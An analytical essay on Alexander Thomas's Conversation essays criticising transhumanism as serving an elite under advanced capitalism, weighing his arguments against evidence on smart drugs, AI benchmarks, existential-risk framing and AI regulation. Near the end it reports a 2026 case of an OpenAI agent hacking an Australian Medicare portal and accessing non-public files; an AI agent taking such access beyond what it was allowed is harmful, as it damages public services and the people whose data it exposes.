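# Alexander Thomas's essays in The Conversation on transhumanism and a future for the elite

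## The author, the idea he criticises and how the essays reached readers

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go radically beyond current human limits on lifespan, intelligence and wellbeing. Alexander Thomas, a filmmaker who lectures in media at the University of East London, is one of its critics. He objects less to the technologies than to the society that will build and sell them. He calls that society advanced capitalism, meaning today's competitive, technology-driven market order, which he treats as a whole way of life and not only an economy. He thinks human enhancement will serve a small elite under those conditions.

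Thomas made this case in two essays for The Conversation, a news site where academics write for the public. The first, from July 2017, is roughly three times as long as the second, from January 2024. His book for academic readers came out in July 2024.

### What transhumanists want

Farman's anthropology encyclopedia entry *Transhumanism* (2022) traces the word to a 1957 essay by the biologist Julian Huxley, who hoped that humanity would transcend itself through spiritual development. Huxley's idea did not involve machines, and it was Robert Ettinger, the physics teacher who popularised cronics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), who brought in technology. An organised movement formed in California in the 1980s, and in 1998 the philosophers David Pearce and Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+.

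Humanity+ gives the movement's official definition in *What is Transhumanism?*, which describes a movement that affirms the possibility and desirability of improving the human condition, "especially by developing and making widely available technologies" that eliminate ageing and greatly enhance human capacities. The words "widely available" matter throughout Thomas's essays. Transhumanists do not officially want a future for the elite, so he has to show that they will get one anyway. They already know of this worry, and their FAQ, which they have been revising since the late 1990s, has an entry on whether the new technologies will benefit only the rich and powerful.

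Transhumanists often sum up their aims as three "supers", which Thomas (2024) uses in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* to distinguish the movement's factions. Nearly all transhumanists want super-longevity, a radically longer life, and some hope for immortality. They disagree about how to achieve this. Campaigners such as Aubrey de Grey favour genetic engineering and other biotechnology, while others hope to move a person's identity from the body to a computer.

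Transhumanists disagree in a similar way about the second aim, superintelligence, which means an AI or an enhanced mind far more capable than any human. Singularitarians expect AI to surpass human minds soon, and some of them see connecting brains to computers as humanity's only hope of surviving that. Transhumanists who regard AI as a tool look to genes and drugs to make people cleverer.

The third aim is lasting happiness, called "superhappiness" in the 2024 essay and "super-wellbeing" in the book. Thomas finds it significant that transhumanists discuss this aim least. Age is easy to measure and there are tests for intelligence, though dubious ones, but people can't discuss wellbeing without saying what they value. The main exception is Pearce, who wrote of "gradients of hedonic bliss" in 1995.

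The means to all three are the NBIC technologies: nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. People group them because progress in one tends to open possibilities in the others, as when better electronics and better neuroscience make a brain implant feasible. Many transhumanists also claim morphological freedom, the right of each person to modify their own body or to refuse modification. In the 2017 essay Thomas uses the phrase more loosely, for the ability to take on new forms through prosthetics or genetic engineering. His argument depends on the stricter sense, which he uses in the book, because he argues that competition may make the right to refuse worth very little.

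Nobody can say exactly when a person would become transhuman. Bostrom's threshold is at least one capacity that significantly exceeds anything current humans can do. Humanity+ calls the concept too vague for a definite answer, and Thomas also expects no clear moment of arrival, only technologies that become steadily more intrusive. This helps his argument because, if the change is gradual and has already begun, how societies have handled existing technologies is evidence of how they will handle later ones.

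The political split within the movement matters more to Thomas's case than the technical ones. The techno-libertarians, whom he associates with Silicon Valley, stress the right of individuals to upgrade themselves. Farman judges this wing dominant and describes its outlook as free-market individualism, with the novelist Ayn Rand as a common influence and little regard for historical inequality. The technoprogressives, the social democratic wing, want enhancement made safe and available to all. Their best-known figure is the sociologist James Hughes, a former president of the World Transhumanist Association, who has tried to distance progressive transhumanism from the Silicon Valley billionaires. The argument that markets will distribute enhancement unfairly applies directly to the libertarians, but Hughes could accept most of it and reply that this is why the state should step in. To answer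 the technoprogressives, Thomas needs the stronger claim that even well-meant policies of inclusion will fail while the present economic order lasts.

Thomas counts anyone who advocates radical technological enhancement as a transhumanist, whether or not they accept the name. This is sensible in some ways, since the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who has had enormous influence on the movement, rejects the label, as does de Grey, and even Bostrom and Hughes have grown ambivalent about it. But the definition is broad. The notes to a podcast interview about the book, The Good Robot's *Transhumanist Fantasies with Alexander Thomas*, list Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Larry Page as followers of transhumanism, along with "apparently the DJ Steve Aoki". Someone can fund a brain-implant company without holding a transhumanist philosophy, and including more people makes it harder to say which beliefs Thomas is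 criticising.

Thomas is a critical posthumanist. Critical posthumanists see humans as dependent on other species, on their environments and on their technologies, and they distrust stories of progress. The name can be confusing because Humanity+ uses "posthuman" to mean a future being whose abilities so far exceed ours that it is no longer clearly human.

### A filmmaker's route to the subject

Thomas's background is in the humanities and film rather than engineering or bioethics. According to his University of East London staff profile, *Dr Alexander Thomas*, he studied English literature and philosophy at Cardiff, then took master's degrees in creative writing at St Andrews and in directing at the University of Westminster. He has directed four short films. The most successful, *Beverley*, won 38 awards and reached the Oscar longlist. LSFF's *Beverley*, a listing for the January 2015 London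 Short Film Festival, describes a 25-minute film about a mixed-race girl in Leicester in 1980 whose move from a decaying inner city to white suburbia does not bring the opportunities she may have hoped for.

Thomas taught in the university's Language Centre before moving to media production, according to *Alexander Thomas*, an entry in Live Forever Club's directory for people interested in longevity. He now leads the undergraduate degree in media production. He also hosts and produces the *A-Z of the Future* podcast, a series of interviews on 26 topics, and has appeared on the BBC Radio 4 programme *Thinking Allowed*.

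Thomas was still a PhD candidate when the first essay came out. He completed his thesis, *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, in December 2022, and the university put it online the following March. The book of the same name grew out of it. In the thesis, Thomas (2022) argues that development under advanced capitalism is incompatible with three values that the transhumanists Max More and Natasha Vita-More profess: inclusivity, plurality and the continuous questioning of knowledge. Philosophers call this an immanent critique because it judges a doctrine by its own stated values.

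Thomas had made the 2022 claim five years earlier in *Super-intelligence and eternal life* (Thomas, 2017), where he quoted the same line from More and Vita-More and drew the same conclusion from it. In that essay he also accused transhumanists of treating technology as a malleable tool that they can turn to any end, and he repeated the sentence almost word for word in his thesis abstract and then in his book. The 2017 essay is therefore best read as an early sketch of a research project, written when Thomas had settled on his main claim but still had to do most of the work of defending it.

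### Where the essays went

The Conversation published the first essay on 31 July 2017, with a subtitle about transhumanism's faithful following it blindly into "a future for the elite". The second, *Transhumanism* (Thomas, 2024), appeared there on 16 January 2024 and turns to the billionaires who promote the idea. The site has two author profiles for him. One describes him as a senior lecturer with a finished PhD who asks whether advanced capitalism is the best setting for such profound changes, and the other describes him chiefly as a film director with a book due in 2024. Neither profile names an article and no third essay has come to light, so it is unclear whether he wrote anything else for the site.

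Other outlets republished both essays, mostly as straight copies. The Conversation allows this without charge, so a repost is a poor measure of interest. Phys.org, a science news site, ran the whole 2017 text on the day it appeared, under the label "Opinion". The copy kept a slip in the closing lines, where Thomas writes that "our politics have never been important" and must have meant "more important". The blog of the Lifeboat Foundation reposted the opening under the Phys.org headline. Bioethics.com ran an excerpt, and on 27 August a blog on ethics and psychology posted the first few paragraphs with a link. Those paragraphs are almost entirely about what the technologies might do, including nanobots and self-directed evolution, and contain hardly any of Thomas's criticism.

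The Conversation also made an audio version, *How transhumanism's faithful follow it blindly into a future for the elite*, for its series *In Depth Out Loud*. Jo Adetunji read it, and Thomas thanks her among his friends in the book.

People who shortened the essay changed it more than people who copied it. Symons summarised it in *The risk of a transhumanist future*, published in August 2017 on the bioethics news site BioEdge. Symons quoted the core of the final section, where Thomas says that transhumanism and advanced capitalism both value progress and efficiency above everything else. Symons also mentioned the military technologies, the enhancement drugs and the worry about authoritarian control. But the word "capitalism" appears only in the quotation. Symons described the danger as "unbridled technological progress" and mentioned social justice only in passing. Symons left out that Thomas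 expects competition to push people into enhancing themselves, and that he fears for those whom automation leaves without work. The summary also omits the elite of the subtitle and all the transhumanist thinkers whom Thomas criticises.

Symons also added a few things. The summary puts "mechanisation" in quotation marks, though Thomas does not use the word, and reports a fear that society will lose its compassion. That is a fair guess at what Thomas means by "humane values", but only Pearce mentions compassion in the essay, in a quotation saying that it is not enough. The result is a general warning about technology going too far, which a reader with no objection to markets could accept. Thomas's argument is more specific and much more contentious.

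Live Forever Club's *Humans may take on new forms through prosthetics or genetic engineering* (2017), written for longevity enthusiasts, reduces the essay to bullet points, most of the early ones about benefits. One bullet mentions a "darker side". Another states that mankind would proceed with the utmost care in developing such a powerful innovation. Thomas had begun that sentence with "Ideally", in a passage about a possible arms race between distrustful states, and without that word his wish reads as a reassurance. The bullet on transhumanism and capitalism omits "above everything else", so the statement that both "value progress and efficiency" sounds favourable. The site's editors also linked Pearce's name to a different David Pearce, an executive at the American hospital group Sanford Health.

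The 2024 essay was also republished, though less widely. The South African technology sites TechCentral (2024) and Stuff republished it within days, on 18 and 20 January. More unusually, a teacher in a French preparatory class, which readies students for the entrance examinations of the country's selective colleges, shortened the text and numbered its lines for study. The students' version, *Billionaires want to use tech to enhance our abilities* (Thomas, 2024), keeps the general charge that transhumanism distracts from present troubles. It omits Musk's company Neuralink and what is probably the essay's most disputable claim, that AI companies gain when governments attend to long-term dangers instead of current harms.

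The book brought Thomas some further attention, including the Good Robot interview, which AIhub's *The Good Robot podcast* (2025) announced that May. Searches found no reader comments on either essay and no Reddit discussion of the 2017 one. They also found no published reply to the 2017 essay from Steve Fuller, the sociologist whose book with Veronika Lipinska takes up much of that essay's second half.

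Pearce does not seem to have answered in print either, though he had reason to. Thomas called Pearce's faith in transhumanism "naive" based on a single ten-year-old quotation, from a 2007 publication of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist organisation. In the acknowledgements to the book, Thomas thanks Pearce, Vita-More and Hughes for conversations about transhumanism, but does not say there what any of them thought of his argument.

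## The 2017 essay: competition, surveillance and exclusion

Thomas built his 2017 essay for The Conversation around More and Vita-More's three values: plurality, inclusivity and the questioning of knowledge. He calls these values incompatible with developing powerful technologies under advanced capitalism. He argues that competition threatens plurality, surveillance threatens the questioning of knowledge, and exclusion threatens inclusivity, though he makes these pairings explicit only in his later book.

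"Incompatible" means more than "difficult", so Thomas has to show that no version of the present order, including one with high taxes and public health care, could make enhancement more plural or inclusive. It isn't enough to show that markets make enhancement less plural or inclusive than it could be.

### Competition

Thomas starts with students who take pills to get better results, and asks whether other students can refuse them without falling behind. He expects the pressure to grow as pills give way to genetic engineering or nanotechnology, until anyone who refuses may end up "socially and economically moribund". In his account, people have to "transcend in order to conform (and survive)", even though going beyond human limits sounds like a liberation.

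An example with invented numbers, not Thomas's, shows how this could work. Two equally able students compete for a prize worth 100. Taking a pill means a loss of 20, counting both its price and its side effects. If only one student takes it, that student wins 90% of the time. The table gives each student's average net gain, first for a pill that only helps win the prize and then for one that also benefits the taker by 40.

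| | Neither takes it | Only one takes it | Both take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill helps only with the prize | 50 each | 70 for the taker, 10 for the other | 30 each |
| Pill also brings 40 of real benefit | 50 each | 110 for the taker, 10 for the other | 70 each |

In the first row, taking the pill is the better choice whatever the other student does, since 70 is more than 50 and 30 is more than 10. So both take it, their chances are even again, and both are worse off than if nobody had invented the pill. In the second row, both still take it, but each now expects 70 instead of 50. Whether competition does harm depends on how much of the gain is only relative to other people. In the book, Thomas illustrates the purely relative case with Daniel Sarewitz's comparison to a crowd in which everyone stands on their toes to get a better view.

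However, a real benefit doesn't preserve plurality. A student who objects to the pill on principle gets 10 in both rows, but she could have expected 50 before the pill existed. Thomas's complaint is about the pressure to conform, and it applies even if everyone who conforms is better off.

The gap between the rewards for winning and losing also matters. The pill costs 20 and raises a student's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, so if it has no other benefit, it is worth taking only when winning is worth at least 50 more than losing. If the loser still got 60, neither student would take it. A government can narrow such gaps with taxes and public services while keeping markets, which casts doubt on the word "incompatible".

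Existing pills are a weak example because they may not give healthy people an advantage. In a double-blind trial, *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 35 single doses of three "smart" drugs (methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine and modafinil) and a placebo, in sessions at least a week apart. In each session, the volunteers tried eight puzzles twice each. Each puzzle had 10 or 12 items with different weights and values, and the volunteers had to find the most valuable set that stayed under a weight limit. Such puzzles reward systematic thinking, and the researchers see them as closer to hard everyday tasks than the usual laboratory tests are.

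The drugs made people try harder. On methylphenidate they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. But each move added less value, because their choices became more random. They found the best answer about as often as on the placebo, roughly half the time, and the average value of their answers fell by a small but statistically significant amount. People who had worked more productively than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, and less productive people tended to rise above it.

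Other research is discouraging. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* reports that the drug made participants feel better but had no effect on cognition, possibly because many were already scoring near the maximum. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a meta-analysis that found methylphenidate had some effect on memory but did not significantly improve attention. The paper describes a "stark discrepancy" between expectations and results.

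Students may take the pills anyway. According to *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”*, they are often drawn to methylphenidate because they think it improves focus. Even a false belief is enough to create the pressure in Thomas's argument. If both students in the example wrongly think that the pill wins 90% of the time, both will take it and both will end up with 30, as before. But a student who refuses a useless pill keeps her even chance and expects 50, while her rival, who takes it, expects 30. So a false belief can make people conform, but it can't make refusers "moribund" unless employers or universities come to share it and choose people accordingly. The experiment by Bowman and colleagues tested neither belief nor competition. Thomas could also reasonably say that he was worried about stronger pills.

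Thomas also applies his argument about competition to states. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was trying to create "metabolically dominant soldiers", and countries that distrust each other could race to build superintelligent AI. The argument is more convincing for states than for students, because the great powers answer to no authority comparable to a university, which can ban a drug and test for it.

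Two details in this passage are wrong, though neither affects the argument much. Thomas attributes the idea of superhuman intelligence as the "ultimate weapon" to the novelist Vernor Vinge (spelled "Verner" in the essay) "in *Radical Evolution*", as though Vinge had written the book. Its author is the journalist Joel Garreau, and the Phys.org copy of the essay shows that the link goes to Garreau's page at the publisher. Thomas also says that Kurzweil expects the singularity, the point at which AI rapidly redesigns itself and leaves humans behind, by 2029. Kurzweil's dates are 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity.

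Thomas ends the section on competition with a much larger claim, that a competitive system could "improve" every aspect of humanity by making it more efficient, and that the predictable result is an efficient technological entity with no purpose that people today would value. He quotes the philosopher Bob Doede, who expects the "commercial imperative" to be "the true architect of the future human". But Doede is writing about a consumerist economy full of media, and consumers also spend a great deal on entertainment, comfort and display. A market in enhancements might make people better at enjoying themselves as well as better at working, and Thomas doesn't explain why efficiency would dominate. He concedes that natural evolution is just as indifferent to what people value, and says only that transhumanism could make the process faster and worse.

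### Surveillance and moral enhancement

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu wants to enhance people's morals so that the species survives. He describes a "Bermuda Triangle of extinction" formed by radical technological power, liberal democracy and human moral nature. He argues that humans evolved in small groups of hunter-gatherers, so they care about few others, distrust strangers and think in the short term. These traits become dangerous once a lone fanatic could make a biological weapon. He regards technological progress as unstoppable, so he concludes that democracy and human nature will have to change.

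Thomas objects that Savulescu looks for the solution in biology and ignores the society that shapes how people behave. In the book, Thomas quotes Savulescu's answer that a biological remedy does not imply a biological cause. A pill, for example, can lower blood pressure that a stressful job has raised. Thomas replies that someone who misunderstands the causes of a social problem may make it worse, which is true but only warns of a risk.

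His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that somebody would have to decide what counts as moral, distribute the treatment and perhaps enforce it. Thomas expects this to fall to the same powerful institutions that may bear much of the blame for the failings. The essay mentions enforcement only as a possibility, but the book shows that it had been proposed. Savulescu and his co-author Ingmar Persson wrote in 2008 that safe and effective moral enhancement should be "obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water". Thomas adds in the book that kindness may be a handicap in a competitive economy, so moral enhancement might not appeal to many people. This fits his argument about competition, because if people are pressured to choose enhancements that help them win, a treatment that mainly helps others will probably have to be compulsory.

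Savulescu also says that people will have to accept less privacy so that the authorities can watch for dangerous individuals. Thomas then asks who benefits from the information. He quotes the internet pioneer Jaron Lanier, who describes digital dossiers on ordinary people as "a new private form of elite money", which the rich trade among themselves while everyone else is shut out. He also cites Michel Foucault's idea of a panoptic society, in which people discipline themselves because they feel constantly watched.

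These two ideas fit together less well than Thomas suggests. The discipline Foucault describes works because people know they may be watched. Lanier's barrier, as Thomas says, is invisible to most people, and people don't usually adjust their behaviour to something they haven't noticed. Both could happen at once, since a person may know about the cameras but nothing about the trade in data. But they need different remedies, because telling people more about data collection would weaken Lanier's barrier and might strengthen Foucault's discipline.

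It is also not obvious how surveillance would stop people from questioning knowledge, the value at stake here. Thomas argues that information technology favours whatever is easy to measure, so GDP counts for more than happiness. He thinks that as invasive devices supply ever more detailed data, the data may "come to define the world". As evidence, he notes that algorithms already show race and gender bias. But people know about that bias because researchers looked for it and newspapers reported their findings, all under advanced capitalism. Thomas has a case that these systems make some kinds of knowledge harder to challenge, but he doesn't show that they stop people from challenging it.

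### Exclusion

The argument behind the essay's subtitle starts with people whom rich societies already fail. The sociologist Saskia Sassen writes of "new logics of expulsion" in global capitalism. Thomas counts among the expelled more than 60,000 migrants who died on their journeys over 20 years, and the disproportionate number of black Americans in prison. His British examples include 30,000 deaths in 2015 that researchers linked to cuts in health and social care, and the deaths in the Grenfell Tower fire in London weeks before he published the essay.

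Thomas then writes that automation may make large parts of the population economically redundant, and he quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who asks what to do with "all the superfluous people". In that future, a small elite would own nearly everything, including the most powerful technologies in history, and everyone else would depend on its benevolence. Thomas has little faith in that benevolence because of how expelled groups are treated today. The elite might come to see the masses as a security threat and use that to justify authoritarian measures.

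The present-day cases are good evidence that wealthy countries let people die whom they could protect. For the forecast to come true, automation would also have to remove most jobs, the owners would have to keep the gains, and voters would have to fail to do anything about it. Thomas writes "may" and "potentially" about the first of these conditions, but by the end of the passage he says that we "would be left with" the elite and the redundant mass, and he hardly discusses what voters or governments could do before that point.

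There is also some tension with his argument about competition, since people the economy no longer needs would not have to enhance themselves to keep a job. Thomas finds a different source of pressure in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014) by Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska, who want the state to encourage technological risk-taking. In their proactionary world, the state would "operate like a venture capitalist writ large", and the law would give people incentives to "speculate with their bio-economic assets", in effect to let others experiment on their bodies in return for a possible gain. People would formally keep the right to refuse, but Thomas points out that those who live on handouts will accept more risk for less reward, so mass unemployment and a thin welfare state would suit this project very well.

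This is the most disturbing part of the essay, and much of the disturbing language comes from Fuller and Lipinska, who write of benefits for the "survivors" of a regime that would permit "many harms along the way". But Thomas significantly alters one quotation by inserting the words "it will lead to" in square brackets. As a result, Fuller and Lipinska appear to say that replacing the natural with the artificial will probably lead to the long-term degradation of the Earth. In the longer quotation in the book, "some proactionaries" would have people concede that degradation as a serious possibility and turn their attention to colonising space. Accepting that the Earth may be lost is bad enough, but it is not the same as predicting that one's own programme will ruin it.

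It is also unclear how many transhumanists share Fuller and Lipinska's views. Thomas admits in the book that most might not advocate Fuller's ideas in full, but defends using them because they follow the logic of existing markets. The ideas are therefore useful for showing where advanced capitalism could go, but are much weaker evidence of what transhumanists want.

### Does enhancement have to be unequal?

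Thomas calls drugs, genetic modification, brain-computer interfaces, prosthetics, life extension and other enhancement technologies "fundamentally inegalitarian". He argues that health care aims at a standard level of wellbeing, whereas enhancement has no limit. For example, a health service can promise to restore everyone's eyesight to normal, but not to give everyone the best eyesight that money could ever buy.

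That is a problem for anyone who wants perfect equality, but it doesn't show that a particular enhancement must stay with the rich. A treatment that added ten healthy years would have a definite cost, and a health service could decide to pay it. Ordinary medicine has no obvious upper limit either. The word "fundamentally" is also hard to reconcile with Thomas's main point, that the economic system is to blame, because changing the system wouldn't fix the inequality if the technologies were unequal by nature.

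Transhumanists have long argued for wide access to enhancement. *Transhumanism Is Not an Alt-Right Conspiracy!*, an article in the American libertarian magazine Reason, quotes Bostrom as writing that "ideally, everybody should have the opportunity to become posthuman". His reasons include fairness, solidarity and less inequality, as well as the more selfish one that wide access improves your own chances. He then argues that because 150,000 people die every day without access to enhancement, wide access is a reason to move as quickly as possible.

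Bostrom says what he hopes for but not how it would happen. Speed helps dying people only if the treatment reaches them, and many people already die of causes doctors know how to prevent. Jacobin's *Why Our Obsession With Extending Lifespans Is a Distraction* (2026) makes a similar complaint from the left, blaming poor working conditions and lack of health care for a widening gap between how long people live and how long they stay healthy.

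A common way to fill the gap in Bostrom's case is to argue that prices will fall. New technologies start out expensive, the rich buy the early versions, and then competition and mass production make them cheap, as happened with mobile phones. This is plausible for a pill whose patent expires, but less so for anything that needs a surgeon. The harm done by the delay also depends on what the enhancement does. Extra years of healthy life are mostly like the real benefit in the second row of the table, because they remain worth having when everyone else has them. Someone who has to wait fifteen years for a life-extending drug may lose a great deal, or die before she gets it, but the drug doesn't become less useful to her because others got it first. With cognitive enhancement the delay could be worse, since early users might use their advantage to earn more and buy the next version first.

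Thomas replies to this in the book that the "already discredited idea of trickledown economics" can't even begin to apply once species diverge. But enhanced people would take time to become anything like a separate species, and if prices fall fast enough, that divergence won't happen. He may be right if prices fall slowly, which his reply assumes.

James Hughes offers a better answer than prices, because he doesn't rely on the market. In *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy*, a London address published in October 2026, Hughes (2026) agrees with much of what Thomas says. He says that without democratic pressure and regulation, innovation "inevitably concentrates power" and makes inequality worse. He wants governments to break that link and share the benefits of new technologies universally, as public goods. In *IEET News*, the newsletter of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging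 Technologies, Hughes (2026) lists the main policies: artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do all the cognitive tasks a human can do) as a public utility, a universal basic income, rights to bodily autonomy and a "Longevity Dividend", the social gain from keeping people healthy for longer.

IEET's earlier programme, *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, calls for public funding of therapies that slow or reverse ageing, and for universal health care to distribute them. It reprints a 2014 declaration that denies any distinction between therapy and enhancement. If that is right, Thomas's contrast between limited health care and limitless enhancement fails. Later in October, Hughes (2026) argued in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* that enhanced people will arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can "regulate, fund, and distribute fairly".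 His example is a woman who still votes, pays taxes and loves her family after receiving a brain implant to treat dementia and, later, gene therapy against ageing.

Thomas would probably say that Hughes has too much faith in technology. He grants in the book that technoprogressives are more willing than others to question capitalism, but thinks that their confidence in progress leads them to deny how new technologies may deepen existing political failures. This is a fair worry about a programme that nobody has enacted, since the possibility of distributing technologies fairly doesn't mean that it will happen. Yet Thomas writes in the book that, unless transhumanist technologies are "a freely and equally available public good", people's ability even to survive is at risk. Hughes asks for almost the same thing. They disagree about whether a democratic state could deliver it while the economy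 remains capitalist, and Thomas gives no argument in the essay that it couldn't. Public schools and health services exist in capitalist countries, though the health cuts that Thomas cites show how insecure they can be.

Hughes's programme deals less well with the argument about competition. If the government gave both students the pill free, neither would be excluded, but the one who didn't want it would have no excuse left for refusing. A legal right to bodily autonomy wouldn't help her much. Higher taxes on winners and better support for losers might, because losing would leave her less badly off. The redistribution in Hughes's programme, rather than wider access, may therefore answer this argument too.

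Hughes also names his opponents, among them Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Elon Musk, while the 2017 essay accuses no billionaire by name. Thomas argues mostly with philosophers and other theorists, few of whom have much control over what companies build. He takes from Sassen the idea that the oppressor is now a complex system "with no obvious centre". This fits his view that competition drives people whatever they intend, but it makes the "small elite" of his forecast strangely anonymous. It also leaves him with little to recommend beyond a politics with "explicit humane values", and he doesn't say who should do what.

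## The 2024 essay: billionaires, AGI and the charge of distraction

In his 2024 essay for The Conversation, Thomas names some members of the elite, beginning with Elon Musk. Musk has reportedly said that he wants humans to achieve "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence", and his company Neuralink develops brain implants partly so that people won't be "left behind". Thomas gives several steps of his argument only a sentence or two each.

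### The argument

Thomas thinks tech billionaires like transhumanism because it suggests that, by building the tools humans will use to take charge of their own evolution, they could be "the central protagonists in the most important moment in history". AGI is the most important of those tools, so OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic are racing to build it even though some experts warn that it could lead to human extinction.

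Thomas argues that these companies gain if the public believes they are close to engineering "a divine power that can create utopia or destroy the world". The fear of destruction helps them too, because governments that worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, may neglect the disinformation and the social and environmental damage that AI already causes. The companies would then benefit from "the resulting regulatory framework", though Thomas doesn't describe this framework or name a law. He adds that a society unable to deal with present harms is unlikely to cope with larger ones, and that if AGI does endanger everyone, everyone will bear the risk while the profits stay private.

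Thomas sees the same pattern in transhumanism as a whole. He argues that its grand story about the future lets billionaires ignore the climate crisis, mass extinction, current wars and the question of who would get the enhancements.

Thomas ends by asking what "enhancement" would mean under three views of the human. If humans are aspiring gods, it would mean more control over nature and the body. If they are animals that depend on other species, they can't improve while those relationships decay. If they are a threat to the environment, enhancement would mean living in ways that do less damage. Thomas clearly dislikes the first view, and suggests that becoming "more-than-human" might mean becoming more responsible. But many enhancements don't require anyone to choose between these aims. A person could want a gene therapy that prevents dementia and also want to protect the rainforest.

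### Were the promises and perils overstated?

Thomas writes that in the short term "the promises and the perils are probably overstated." His only support for this is the companies' motive for exaggerating. He gives no date and no evidence about what AI systems could do. The motive is a good reason to check the companies' claims, but it doesn't show that the claims are wrong.

One way to check is to give AI systems work that people have already been paid to do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 such projects, most of them from freelancers, in fields ranging from game development to architecture. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

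In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). On the researchers' 230 private scoring projects, that would be a rise from about six successes to about 95 in thirteen months. The agent still fails most projects, and the index excludes physical work and work that requires talking to the client.

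Neither utopia nor the end of the world has arrived in the nearly three years since the essay, so Thomas's sentence is correct if he meant only that. But a reader in 2024 would probably have concluded from it that AI was not about to become much more capable, which was wrong. AI's progress since then lends some support to his 2017 essay, which forecast that automation would make large parts of the population redundant. That forecast was easier to dismiss when the best agent failed 39 projects out of 40, though completing a project is not the same as replacing a worker.

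The perils have also become more concrete. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI took months to disclose the hack, and *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious. Emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) suggest the government was slow too. In November the same magazine reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, considered the direct effects minor.

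Thomas contrasts "safety" with actual harms, but the breach involves both. An AI agent breaking into a government system is a present harm to a public service. It is also a small example of what safety researchers fear, though very far from extinction.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Others had made the charge of distraction before Thomas. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in which the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

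*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments that tested the idea with 10,800 people. The first, with 3,000 Americans, ran on 1 February 2024, about two weeks after Thomas's essay came out. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

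One group of participants saw five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group saw five about its present harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated various outcomes, including present harms such as bias and misinformation. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings of present harms.

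| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the numbers should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Only the first change, a small increase in concern, clearly survived the correction. The headlines did raise people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants still thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

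This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. Participants also gave separate ratings, so they could raise one without lowering another, whereas a parliament that spends a month on one bill has a month less for the rest.

The experiments also can't show how lobbying affects lawmakers, which was Thomas's subject. He said companies would benefit if they could make governments focus on the wrong risks. Testing this would mean finding out which bills lawmakers took up or dropped after companies lobbied them. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in citing the experiments as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

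Talk of extinction may be a poor way to hold the public's attention, though a company that lobbies officials in private doesn't need that attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such talk has not led to sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They find that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

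### Who gains from the rules?

There was little American law on the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models when Thomas wrote about a "resulting regulatory framework", but there is more now. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), they will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

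The New York law exempts most start-ups, because few earn $500 million a year. It doesn't require much of the largest companies either. The maximum fine for a first violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company it covers. If such laws suit big companies, the more likely reason is that they are mild rather than that they shut out competitors.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants much stricter rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a federal law with risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside the companies and limits on the speed of development. He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the government could block a model's release, or even its training, if the risk to the public were unacceptable.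 A much more capable model would also have to go through a waiting period before it could help build its successors. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.

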